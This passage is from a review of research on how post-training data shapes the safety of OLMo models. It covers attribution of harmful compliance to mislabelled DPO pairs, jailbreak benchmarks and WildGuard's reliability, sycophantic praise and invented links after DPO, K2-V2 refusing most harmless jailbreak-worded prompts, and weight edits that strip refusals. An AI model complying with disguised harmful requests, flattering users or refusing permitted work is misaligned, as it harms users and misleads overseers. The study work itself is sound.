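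Some filtering experiments already include this comparison. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models, the RMU model regained its biology knowledge much sooner than the one trained on weakly filtered text. RMU had therefore left something in the model that was missing from a model trained without the labelled biology articles. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the RMU model recovered its medical ability only somewhat sooner than a model trained on filtered documents, but far sooner than one trained on filtered tokens. How well RMU appears to remove knowledge therefore depends on which filtered model it is compared with. Document filtering leaves some medical text in the corpus, so a model trained that way only approximates one that never saw any.

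A filtered model also differs from the original in more ways than lacking the target knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, it was trained on replacement text and missed a lot of harmless material that the filter had deleted. An unlearning method that targets only hazardous papers should leave that harmless knowledge in place, so the unlearned model may legitimately retain more knowledge than the filtered one. Different random seeds add further differences. The four filtered models, which also differed in their filter settings, scored up to seven points apart on LAMBADA, so researchers who compare an unlearned model with only one of them could mistake such a difference for an effect of unlearning.

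## Tracing unsafe behaviour to training examples

Researchers have to decide which text is the problem before they can filter it out of a corpus or unlearn it. Often they don't know which training examples caused a model to misbehave. Training data attribution methods try to identify those examples. They take a trained model, some examples of the behaviour and a set of training data, and score each training example by how much it contributed to the behaviour. OLMoTrace does less, finding only training text that matches a model's answer word for word.

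Ideally, researchers would score a training example by training the model again without it and measuring the change. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say this takes too much computation to be practical for language models. Even approximate versions need hundreds of training runs, so researchers rely on signals that take less computation.

### Three ways to rank training examples

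Gradient methods compare corrections to the weights. Let T be a set of unwanted answers, z a training example, and ∇L the list of corrections that a piece of text would produce, one for each weight. The score is

score(z) = cos(∇L(T), ∇L(z)).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high score means a training step on z would also have made the unwanted answers more probable. Influence functions, an older method, also account for the curvature of the loss, which takes much more computation.

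Gradient methods work less well on long answers. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that most words in a harmful answer are ordinary, and that their gradients outweigh those of the few harmful words. They therefore ran a safety classifier over more than 40,000 training examples, checked by hand the fewer than 200 it flagged, and used the confirmed ones as T. This improved the ranking, but it works only for harms that an existing classifier can recognise.

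Other methods compare the model's internal representations of a training example and the unwanted answer by measuring how similar its activations are. This usually takes less compute because it doesn't require calculating corrections.

The remaining option is to use another model to rate every training example, for instance for toxicity. This method doesn't examine the model under investigation, so it cannot show whether an example affected that model.

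Whatever the method, a ranking of training examples is only a hypothesis about what caused the behaviour. An example can score highly because it shares a subject or style with the unwanted answer. Removing it may change nothing if thousands of other examples have the same effect. To test the ranking, researchers have to remove the top examples, retrain from the same starting point and measure the behaviour again. They also need a control run with the same number of examples removed at random.

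### Why OLMo 2 complies with some harmful requests

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran this test on OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Ai2 had post-trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. To make the pairs, Ai2 collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. For each prompt, Ai2 used the best answer as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

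After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused almost all the harmful requests in the test. After DPO, it still refused them on their own, but it sometimes complied when the user added an unrelated formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri measured this with 120 real prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They generated 100 answers to each prompt and used GPT-5-mini to judge them. A person checked 500 of the judgements and agreed with 90.6% of them.

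On average, about 7.6% of the answers were harmful, but the rate varied greatly between prompts. Compliance with a request for false claims about a competitor rose from 0% to 95% when the request included a word limit. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the average was 25%. Standard safety tests would miss the problem because they present harmful requests without such additions.

To trace the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the DPO model, and only with the added instruction, gave a harmful answer. For each one they calculated

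b = a(harmful answer) − a(harmless answer),

where a is the average activation at one layer of the supervised model as it reads the prompt and the answer. The average of the 150 results is the probe. For each preference pair they calculated

d = a(accepted answer) − a(rejected answer),

and ranked the pairs by the cosine between d and the probe. As a check, they added the probe to the supervised model's activations. Harmful answers to requests with an added instruction rose from 0% to 29%, while requests without one were barely affected.

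They compared the probe with LESS, a gradient method they adapted to preference pairs, and with a judge, GPT-5-mini, which ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. They then either removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped the accepted and rejected answers in them, and repeated DPO from the supervised checkpoint. The table gives the cost of ranking all the pairs and the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. Retraining on the unmodified data gave 7.6% harmful answers.

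| Ranking | Cost | Removed: 3,000 | Removed: 12,000 | Removed: 30,000 | Swapped: 3,000 | Swapped: 12,000 | Swapped: 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Gradient | $320 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Probe | $30 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Judge | $500 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Removing 30,000 preference pairs selected by the probe, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs cut harmful answers by 78%. Removing pairs at random had little effect, so these results are good evidence that the preference data caused the behaviour.

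The evidence that the probe ranks pairs best is weaker. With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe beat the judge by 0.7 points, but the three random removals ended 1.5 points apart, which suggests how much retraining results vary by chance. The reported margins of error cover only variation between prompts. With only 3,000 pairs removed, the judge and the gradient method did better than the probe, so a developer who wanted to discard as little data as possible might prefer one of them.

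Swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful answers by about a third. It lowered the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 72.5% to 68.5%, and swapping the probe's choices lowered it to 68.2%. Part of the 78% reduction may therefore come from weakening preference training in general. Removing pairs did not harm mathematics or instruction following, though the models refused harmless requests slightly more often. Skipping DPO would lower the GSM8K score much more, since the supervised model scored only 53.8%.

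The $30 covers 12 hours on one processor but not the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, two models each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with the added instruction and 100 times without it. GPT-5-mini then scored these 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the judge processed to rank the whole dataset. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge did not require them, so the judge may be the cheapest of the three methods for a single behaviour.

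### What the responsible pairs looked like

In the pairs that the probe ranked highest, the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri call these pairs mislabelled. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account from Aranguri's employer, Goodfire, gives five examples, mostly crude or sexual comedy, along with a poem mocking a public figure's looks. Some developers would want a model to write that poem, so whether such a pair is mislabelled depends on the developer's policy. But the experiment indicates that pairs like these also weakened refusals of more serious requests.

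The researchers also asked which of the 20 source models had supplied the answers responsible for the harmful behaviour. Removing every pair containing an answer from the four models most over-represented among the probe's top 3,000 lowered the harmful rate to 2.3%. A variant that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately gave a slightly different four, and removing those lowered the rate to 1.2%, the lowest of all. It is hard to blame particular models, though, because each of these sets had supplied about a quarter of all accepted answers and there was no control run that removed four randomly chosen models. The judge's four were entirely different, and removing them also lowered the rate, to 3.0%.

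Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find unexpected behaviours without specifying them in advance. They calculated the same kind of vector for random user prompts and random preference pairs, then clustered the similarities. The clusters showed that DPO had taught the model to use about six times as much bold text, to answer greetings at greater length and to comply with more harmful requests. In the paper they present the compliance problem as a discovery of this method, but in the company's account they say they first noticed it through the prompts' unusual format, and do not claim that clustering alone would have found it. A check on Olmo 3 7B was more encouraging for the method. The clusters pointed to harmful role-play, and on those prompts the share of harmful answers rose from 39% before DPO to 70% after.

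Xiao and Aranguri tested only OLMo because retraining requires the preference data, the training code and the checkpoint from just before DPO. They describe OLMo as the only recent, competitive family that provides all three. Their method doesn't require full openness, since it never uses the pretraining text. Anyone with an open-weight base model and a public post-training dataset could train the supervised checkpoint themselves.

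### Predicting what preference data will teach

In Goodfire's next project, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of preference data before training on it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the example answers in Dolci, Ai2's post-training collection for Olmo 3, then examined Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs.

They ran the pairs through a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, and grouped components that tend to respond together into concepts, such as refusal phrases or religious discussion. Each pair received a score u for how much more of a concept the accepted answer contained than the rejected one. For each group of similar pairs they calculated

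Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it.

Subtracting the outside average corrects for the fact that accepted answers may be longer and so contain more of everything. If Δ is large and positive, preference training should strengthen the concept in that context.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues generated answers to Dolci prompts before and after training the model with DPO, and measured how much each concept had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes for concepts across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58% for concepts tied to a particular kind of prompt (R² = 0.58). Many of those prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

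An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it measures agreement between two sets of concept scores from the same autoencoder, so the test would miss any change that the autoencoder does not represent. The prompts also came from the training data, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model behaves on other requests.

Goodfire's post *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on Dolci made models more likely to answer harmful requests, particularly ones presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this to pairs in which the accepted answer plays along with the fiction and the rejected one refuses. It says that training on corrected data avoided the loss of safety and kept the gains in general performance.

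Another group of preference pairs rewarded stories about characters whose flatulence kills nearby fish, a behaviour developers would be unlikely to test for. Ettinger and colleagues expected preference data to make answers too long and adjusted Dolci to prevent this, but developers can only adjust for faults they think of.

After DPO, the model supplied many more web links on sensitive subjects, almost all of them invented, and praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire's corrections only partly reduced the invented links and did not eliminate the praise. In a separate test, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5% of the prompts, including a habit of mentioning goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Several corrections greatly reduced this habit, but the team had built them from examples of it, so this part of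 the test shows only that the corrections can reduce a known fault. Goodfire is building these tools into a commercial product, and outside replication would make its claims more convincing.

Ai2 (2026) describes the work as an investigation of Olmo and quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire saying that the team measured effects against the official Olmo checkpoints. Antoine Buteau's *Post-Training Is Where Models Learn Bad Habits*, a summary of the paper, lists Olmo 3.1 32B among the larger models tested. However, the two R² figures come from Llama trained on Ai2's data.

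### How reliable are the rankings?

Jiao and colleagues tested attribution methods on cases where they knew the right answer. In their toxicity test, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first. They then made the test harder by adding safe examples that look similar, such as refusals of toxic requests. The table gives scores for two methods applied to Llama 3.1 8B and for two safety classifiers, which judge text without using the trained model. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order would score below 0.01.

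| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient (LESS) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Wildguard classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The attribution methods misidentified refusals as unsafe text because the two resemble each other, while the classifiers were almost unaffected. This is a serious weakness, since post-training data normally includes refusals. Preference pairs may avoid it because, when a pair contains both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common. In the OLMo 2 study, the accepted answer was a refusal in all five of the lowest-ranked pairs.

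Attribution methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training examples, such as Microsoft with Google, so that matching words no longer identified the source. On Llama 3.1 8B, a gradient method and the comparison of activations each found about 63% of the relevant examples within their top 50, compared with 31% for a word search. Two of the more elaborate gradient methods could not run on a model of that size. No method was consistently best across all the tasks.

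Results from supervised fine-tuning are less encouraging. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers used probes, a judge and variants of the activation method to try to remove the examples responsible for broad behaviours of Olmo 3 7B. Removing the top-ranked examples often worked less well than removing random ones. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly shifts the model into the role of an assistant, and that almost any part of the data can cause this shift. Refusal was the main exception. The OLMo 2 study also concerned refusal, so its success may not carry over to other behaviours.

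### From preference pairs to pretraining text

Preference data suits this kind of investigation because researchers can check their rankings of training examples by retraining. Xiao and Aranguri's results required about 40 complete DPO runs, and repeating pretraining that many times would be impractical.

Even ranking the text would take a lot of computation. The gradient method took 128 processor-hours for 378,341 pairs. At the same rate per item, the 9.7 billion web documents behind Dolma 3 would take about 3.3 million hours, nearly three times the computation used to train the larger Olmo 3 base model. Comparing activations would take about 300,000 hours. Researchers can reduce the work by ranking only a sample or searching for likely documents first, but they may then miss the documents that caused the behaviour.

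A pretraining document also has no rejected counterpart to subtract, so subject and style are harder to separate from the behaviour itself.

Researchers have begun to trace abilities through pretraining data. Ai2 describes a study in which an independent team looked for the documents behind Olmo's social reasoning. The score on SocialIQA, a test of that ability, fell further when the team removed the documents it had identified than when it removed random documents from the same category. To trace an unsafe behaviour, researchers could train small models with and without the suspected documents, as the filtering studies did, but they would still not know whether the larger model had learned the behaviour from those documents.

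## The OLMo models' own safety evaluations

Ai2 publishes safety scores for each generation of OLMo, and its evaluations cover far more kinds of request than studies that trace a single fault. For Olmo 3, it gives scores after every stage of post-training, so readers can see which stages made refusals better or worse and look up the data used in them.

The 2024 report on the first OLMo covered toxicity and truthfulness. For OLMo 2, Ai2 reused the six tests from *Tulu 3* (2024), its earlier project on post-training. They mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones, and still answers harmless ones. The team consulted these tests while building its models. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept them and added four that they had not used during development.

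### The ten benchmarks

The first six rows are the development tests, which all use WildGuard to judge the answers. WildGuard is a classifier that labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful, and whether an answer is a refusal.

| Benchmark | Content | What raises the score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 harmful prompts, from cybercrime to copyright | Answers without harmful content | WildGuard |
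| DoAnythingNow | 300 harmful requests inside well-known jailbreak templates | Refusals | WildGuard |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts using 13 kinds of attack | Refusals | WildGuard |
| WildGuard-Test | 749 adversarial prompts | Answers without harmful content | WildGuard |
| WildJailbreak-Test | 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all worded like jailbreaks | Refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones | WildGuard |
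| XSTest | 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them | Refusing the unsafe ones and answering the safe ones | WildGuard |
| ToxiGen | 1,400 prompts asking for more hateful sentences like ten examples | Sentences that are not toxic | ToxiGen's classifier |
| StrongReject | 2,294 forbidden requests, most using one of 37 jailbreak techniques | Answers that give little or no help | A classifier based on Gemma 2B |
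| WMDP | 734 multiple-choice questions | Wrong answers | Exact match |
| BBQ | 4,482 multiple-choice questions about social groups | Right answers | Exact match |

Ettinger and colleagues report all scores so that higher means safer, except for two separate measures of bias in BBQ. Most of the tests use refusal accuracy or a similar measure. But scores on HarmBench and WildGuard-Test depend on whether the answer is harmful, while scores on DoAnythingNow and TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger depend on whether it is a refusal. A vague, harmless paragraph in reply to a harmful request would therefore pass the first two tests and fail the other two.

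WMDP needs the most careful interpretation because its safety score is the error rate. Random guessing scores about 75, and answering everything correctly scores 0. Of the models tested without reasoning, OLMo 2 7B scored 51.6, Olmo 3 7B 45.5 and Qwen 3 8B 35.8. Their MMLU scores run in the opposite order, at 61.6, 69.1 and 80.4, so the models that score as safer may simply know less. Answers in the wrong format also count as errors and raise the safety score. More than half the questions in the full benchmark concern computer security, and the sample has the same proportions, so the result is weak evidence about biological knowledge.

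BBQ tests for stereotypes, partly with questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, such as which of two people committed a theft. The correct choice on these questions is that nobody can tell, and the bias measures record how far the model's other choices favour the stereotype. Nearly all the models scored between 99 and 100 on ToxiGen, so it hardly separates them.

### How the models compare

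The table gives the average score on the six development benchmarks and some of the individual scores. "Reasoning" models write out their thinking before they answer, and "direct" models do not. Olmo 3's reasoning version is called Think and its direct version is called Instruct. Apertus and OLMo 2 are direct models. K2-V2 is a fully open model from the LLM360 project.

| Model | Average | DoAnythingNow | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful refused | WildJailbreak, harmless answered | StrongReject | WMDP errors |
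|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 70.7 | 23.4 | 75.4 | 39.0 | 98.8 | 79.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 68.3 | 53.1 | 74.0 | 12.3 | 99.7 | 73.4 | 34.9 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 87.6 | 75.2 | 94.9 | 69.1 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 45.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 91.1 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 76.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 51.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 71.1 | 43.1 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 94.4 | 76.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B, direct | 78.4 | 81.2 | 74.2 | 21.2 | 99.3 | 83.5 | 35.8 |
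| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 68.8 | 20.2 | 73.5 | 25.6 | 99.7 | 80.8 | 34.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.6 | 54.7 | 89.7 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 69.0 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 12.6 | 100.0 | 79.3 | 24.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | 88.5 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 5.7 | 90.7 | 35.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 89.5 | 85.2 | 96.0 | 60.5 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 84.2 | 73.3 | 89.0 | 50.3 | 99.1 | 87.4 | 42.6 |
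| Apertus 70B | 77.1 | 43.6 | 84.4 | 50.9 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B, direct | 81.6 | 87.7 | 77.3 | 25.7 | 99.3 | 86.9 | 28.6 |

Both Instruct models did better on average than Apertus and Qwen 3 models of similar or larger size. At 32 billion parameters, the average rose from 84.2 for OLMo 2 to 89.5 for Olmo 3, but at 7 billion it fell from 91.1 to 87.6, mostly because Olmo 3 complied with DoAnythingNow prompts more often. OLMo 2 7B has the highest average in the table, but Xiao and Aranguri found that it complied with some harmful requests when they added a formatting instruction.

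The average also rewards too much refusal. K2-V2 refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones, and its average of 88.5 is still the highest among the reasoning models. WildJailbreak contributes a single score, the mean of its harmful and harmless parts, so K2-V2 got about 53 for it and near-perfect marks on most of the other tests. Suppose a model refused every prompt, and WildGuard labelled all the refusals as harmless. It would score 100 on four of the tests, 50 on WildJailbreak and 44.4 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Its average would be

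(4 × 100 + 50 + 44.4) / 6 = 82.4,

which is higher than eight of the 14 models in the table.

K2-V2 scored 87.9 on XSTest, so it does not refuse everything. It made at most about 54 mistakes on 450 prompts, so it answered at least 78% of the safe ones. The safe XSTest prompts are ordinary questions containing alarming words, whereas WildJailbreak's harmless prompts imitate the wording of jailbreaks. K2-V2 has apparently learned to refuse jailbreak-style wording whatever the request, which would be a problem for novelists and others who set up elaborate scenes.

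### The safety data used in post-training

Deliberate safety training of OLMo 2 seems to have begun in post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists web pages, instruction exercises, questions and answers, academic papers, encyclopedias and mathematics as midtraining sources, but no separate safety collection.

The safety examples for Olmo 3 come from three public collections that Ai2 had already used for Tülu 3. CoCoNot teaches a model when it should not comply. WildGuardMix was built for the WildGuard classifier. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some worded like jailbreaks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, reports that adding more of it to the fine-tuning data of an earlier 7-billion-parameter Ai2 model made the model safer without reducing its general ability.

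Ettinger and colleagues used about 86,000 safety prompts (3.8% of the total) in the supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Think model and about 12,000 (5.9%) in its preference training. For the Instruct models, they used about 110,000 safety prompts (5.1%) in supervised fine-tuning and 27,000 (10.3%) in preference training. The reinforcement learning data consists of mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category.

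In small trials, the team also measured how safety data affected other skills. They added up to 100,000 safety examples to a basic mixture of 100,000 others and fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on the result. For a direct model, the average on eight general tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0, with the largest drop in coding. For a reasoning model, the average on nine tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9. These tests did not include safety benchmarks, so the trials do not show how much the added examples improved safety.

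### Refusals at each stage

The next table follows the WildJailbreak results through post-training. The preference stage is DPO, and the final model has also had reinforcement learning.

| Model | Harmful refused: supervised | Harmful refused: preference | Harmful refused: final | Harmless answered: supervised | Harmless answered: preference | Harmless answered: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
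| Think 7B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Think 32B, version 3.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Think 32B, version 3.1 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 71.7 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 92.3 |
| Instruct 7B | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Instruct 32B | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The Think models were already weak after supervised fine-tuning, although they had trained on tens of thousands of WildJailbreak prompts. The most likely cause is the answers they were trained to give to those prompts. Ettinger and colleagues had DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, write new reasoning and answers for the Think models' safety prompts. If R1 complied with many of the disguised requests, the Think models would have learned to do the same. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 refused only 13.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, close to the Think model's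 17.6%. The team's filters removed 1% to 2% of the safety examples, mainly for faults such as missing text or mentions of other developers. The team describes no check on whether R1's answers to harmful requests were safe.

Results from the Instruct models support this explanation. The team began their supervised training from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and used safety prompts from the same three collections, but with direct answers and no written reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the share of harmful prompts refused rose from 17.6% to 83.5%. Other parts of the data also changed, and reasoning may itself make a model easier to jailbreak, since Qwen 3 32B refused half as many of these prompts with reasoning as without it. But both results came from the same pretraining, so post-training must account for the difference. Ai2 published the Think data, so counting how often R1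 refused would settle part of the question.

Preference training then cut the 32B Instruct model's refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 83.5% to 51.5% and raised the share of harmless ones it answered from 86.9% to 99.6%. The preferred answers may explain both changes. Ettinger and colleagues took many of them from Qwen 3 32B and paired them with rejected answers from a much smaller Qwen model, to create a large contrast in ability. Without reasoning, Qwen 3 32B refuses 25.7% of the harmful prompts and answers 99.3% of the harmless ones, so preference training moved the Instruct model towards it on both measures. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because the Instruct model's HarmBench score rose from 90.5 to 93.9, although Qwen's is only 77.3. The data also included pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, with answers from more than 20 models.

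### The change in version 3.1

The first 32B Think model refused 25.6% of the 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts and about a fifth of the DoAnythingNow prompts. Ai2 then continued its reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which refused 71.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. The share of the 250 harmless WildJailbreak prompts it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. The average of the six development tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

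The safety average rose by almost 15 points, but Ettinger and colleagues do not explain why. They discuss the gains in mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, and describe most other benchmarks as largely unchanged.

The general chat part of the reinforcement learning data may be one cause. About 7,100 of its 105,000 prompts came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning collection, which contains the three safety sets. GPT-4.1 rewrote these prompts and extracted a reference answer for each, and a judge model rewarded answers that compared well with the reference. If some of the prompts were harmful requests with refusals as reference answers, the model would have earned rewards for refusing. The 7B model and version 3.0 went through the data roughly once, and version 3.1 nearly three times if the batch size stayed the same. This would fit the small gains in the 7B model and version 3.0 and the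 large gain in version 3.1.

This explanation is a guess. The published filtering steps neither remove nor deliberately keep safety prompts, and the rewriting may have removed any refusals. A researcher could test it by searching the public data for safety prompts and repeating the reinforcement learning without them.

Some safety measures were worse after the longer run. BBQ accuracy fell from 88.2 to 85.5, and the bias score on questions without enough information to answer rose from 9.2 to 12.3. Refusing jailbreaks and avoiding stereotypes are separate abilities, and an average over only the jailbreak tests would not show this decline.

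### Training data, tests and judge from the same sources

WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak supply safety examples for post-training, and two of the six development tests come from the same projects. The models are therefore trained on prompts much like those in these two tests. WildGuard also judges all six tests.

Ettinger and colleagues removed copied questions by deleting any training example that contained at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) assembled test prompts for small models tuned on Tülu 3's data and had to discard some because they also appeared in that data. But a search for matching words cannot remove a shared style. If the same procedure produced the training and test prompts, a model can learn the style of the test prompts without having seen any of them.

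The results suggest that familiarity with WildJailbreak helped the Olmo models on that test. The 7B Instruct model refused harmful WildJailbreak prompts 48 percentage points more often than Qwen 3 8B without reasoning, and the 32B model refused them 35 points more often than Qwen 3 32B. On StrongReject, which is held out and has its own judge, both leads were about five points. On DoAnythingNow, the Qwen models did slightly better. However, Olmo also led by about 20 points on HarmBench, which is not among its training sources. The gaps are not strictly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring, but the WildJailbreak score probably overstates how well the models would resist unfamiliar jailbreaks. Qwen's training data is not public, so the comparison may understate or overstate the advantage.

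WildGuard's mistakes can affect all six development tests. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which WildGuard agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Other language models fine-tuned as judges reached about 0.81, and searching for typical refusal phrases reached 0.37. When two members of Chang's team independently labelled 1,200 answers, they agreed on which were refusals at a kappa of only 0.65, so some of WildGuard's errors may come from answers that are hard to classify. The shared training data adds a different risk. If a kind of harm is missing from WildGuardMix, the model may not learn to avoid it and WildGuard may not learn to notice it.

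The four held-out tests don't depend on WildGuard, so StrongReject is the most useful check on the jailbreak results. Version 3.1 of the Think model scored 90.5 on StrongReject, up from 80.8 for version 3.0. That gain is much smaller than the one on WildJailbreak, but because StrongReject also shows a gain, an error specific to WildGuard is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### What the tests leave out

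All ten benchmarks consist of questions or requests that the model answers in text. None tests what the model does when it can use tools, even though Ettinger and colleagues trained the Instruct models on about 228,000 examples of tool use and measured how well they search the web and call software functions. A model could therefore score well on every safety benchmark and still delete the wrong files or follow an instruction hidden in a web page. The tool-use training data includes refusals, but only of requests that the available tools cannot fulfil, such as a calculation the software does not support.

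The suite also has no test for deception or for deferring to a user's mistaken opinion, which Huang and Cai measured separately in Olmo 3's checkpoints. For the Think models, the team's evaluation settings remove the reasoning before scoring, so harmful material there would not count if the final answer was a refusal, even though readers of the full output would see it.

The safety results also cover only the post-trained models. Ettinger and colleagues compare base models only on knowledge, mathematics and code, so the published tables cannot show whether Dolma 3 made the models more toxic than another corpus would have, or how much of any such effect later training removed. The scores are averages over three evaluation runs, which reduces the effect of random sampling but not of the particular training run. Chang and colleagues found that models differing only in pretraining seed are vulnerable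 to noticeably different jailbreaks.

For open-weight and fully open models, perhaps the suite's largest omission is resistance to modification. The suite tests the model only as Ai2 released it, before anyone has fine-tuned it or edited its weights to stop it refusing. Young tested such edits on older and newer versions of models from several developers, including OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B, and counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused. With one family of methods, Olmo 3.1 kept more of its refusals than OLMo 2. Among the five pairs of models, this was the only change between generations that clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. The results for a different kind of edit are less certain because they come from a single run per model.

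Young gave every method the same limited search and the same limit on changes to the model's ordinary output, so the results do not show what an attacker with more time could achieve. The judge was again WildGuard. Young notes that nobody has checked it against human labels on edited models, whose answers can avoid the usual wording of a refusal without giving real help.

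## What small models and few runs can show

Ai2's safety tables cover finished models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the researchers who changed the training text worked with smaller models, and many trained each version only once, because that was all they could afford. Both choices limit what developers of much larger models can learn from their results.

### The size of the experiments

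Researchers usually compare training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. A common estimate for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the corrections to the weights takes about four more. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the estimate is

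6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²².

O'Brien and colleagues put the real figure at about 3.1 × 10²², which is higher than the formula gives, mainly because they recalculated intermediate results to save memory. The formula leaves out such overheads, so it is better for comparing runs than for planning a budget.

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the two numbers used in the formula. As a rough comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 440 times the estimate for one *Deep Ignorance* model.

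In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model on text that contained ten experiments. Chang and colleagues studied 75 pretraining runs to find out how much models differ by chance. The table lists these two projects with some of the others and uses the same formula for all of them.

| Project | Parameters | Tokens per run | Pretraining runs | Seeds per version | Operations per run |
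|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, toxic text | 1 billion | 20–26 billion | 12 | 2 | 1.2–1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Chang and colleagues, jailbreaks | 1 billion | 100 billion | 75 | 3 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, ten experiments | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 1 | 1 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Souly and colleagues, backdoors (largest size) | 13 billion | 260 billion | 9 | 3 | 2.0 × 10²² |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biothreat filtering | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 4, continued as 8 | 1 | 2.3 × 10²² |
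| Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 | 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | 1 | 1 | up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

The toxicity experiment was the cheapest. Li and colleagues trained 12 models (six shares of 4chan text, two seeds each), and each took at most 12 hours on 16 processors. That is at most

12 × 12 × 16 = 2,304 processor-hours

for the whole experiment, or about 15% of the 15,632 hours that one *Deep Ignorance* model took. The true computation may be lower than the table suggests. The paper describes a model with 24 layers and an internal width of 1,024, which would normally give about half a billion parameters, not a billion.

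O'Brien and colleagues varied the training data instead of repeating runs. They released four checkpoints from the end of the main pretraining stage, one for each filter setting, and eight models that seem to continue from them with different midtraining text. If they do, the strong-filter and weak-filter models share their first 500 billion tokens of training, and the close agreement between them is weaker evidence against chance than agreement between separate runs would be.

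### What small models cannot do

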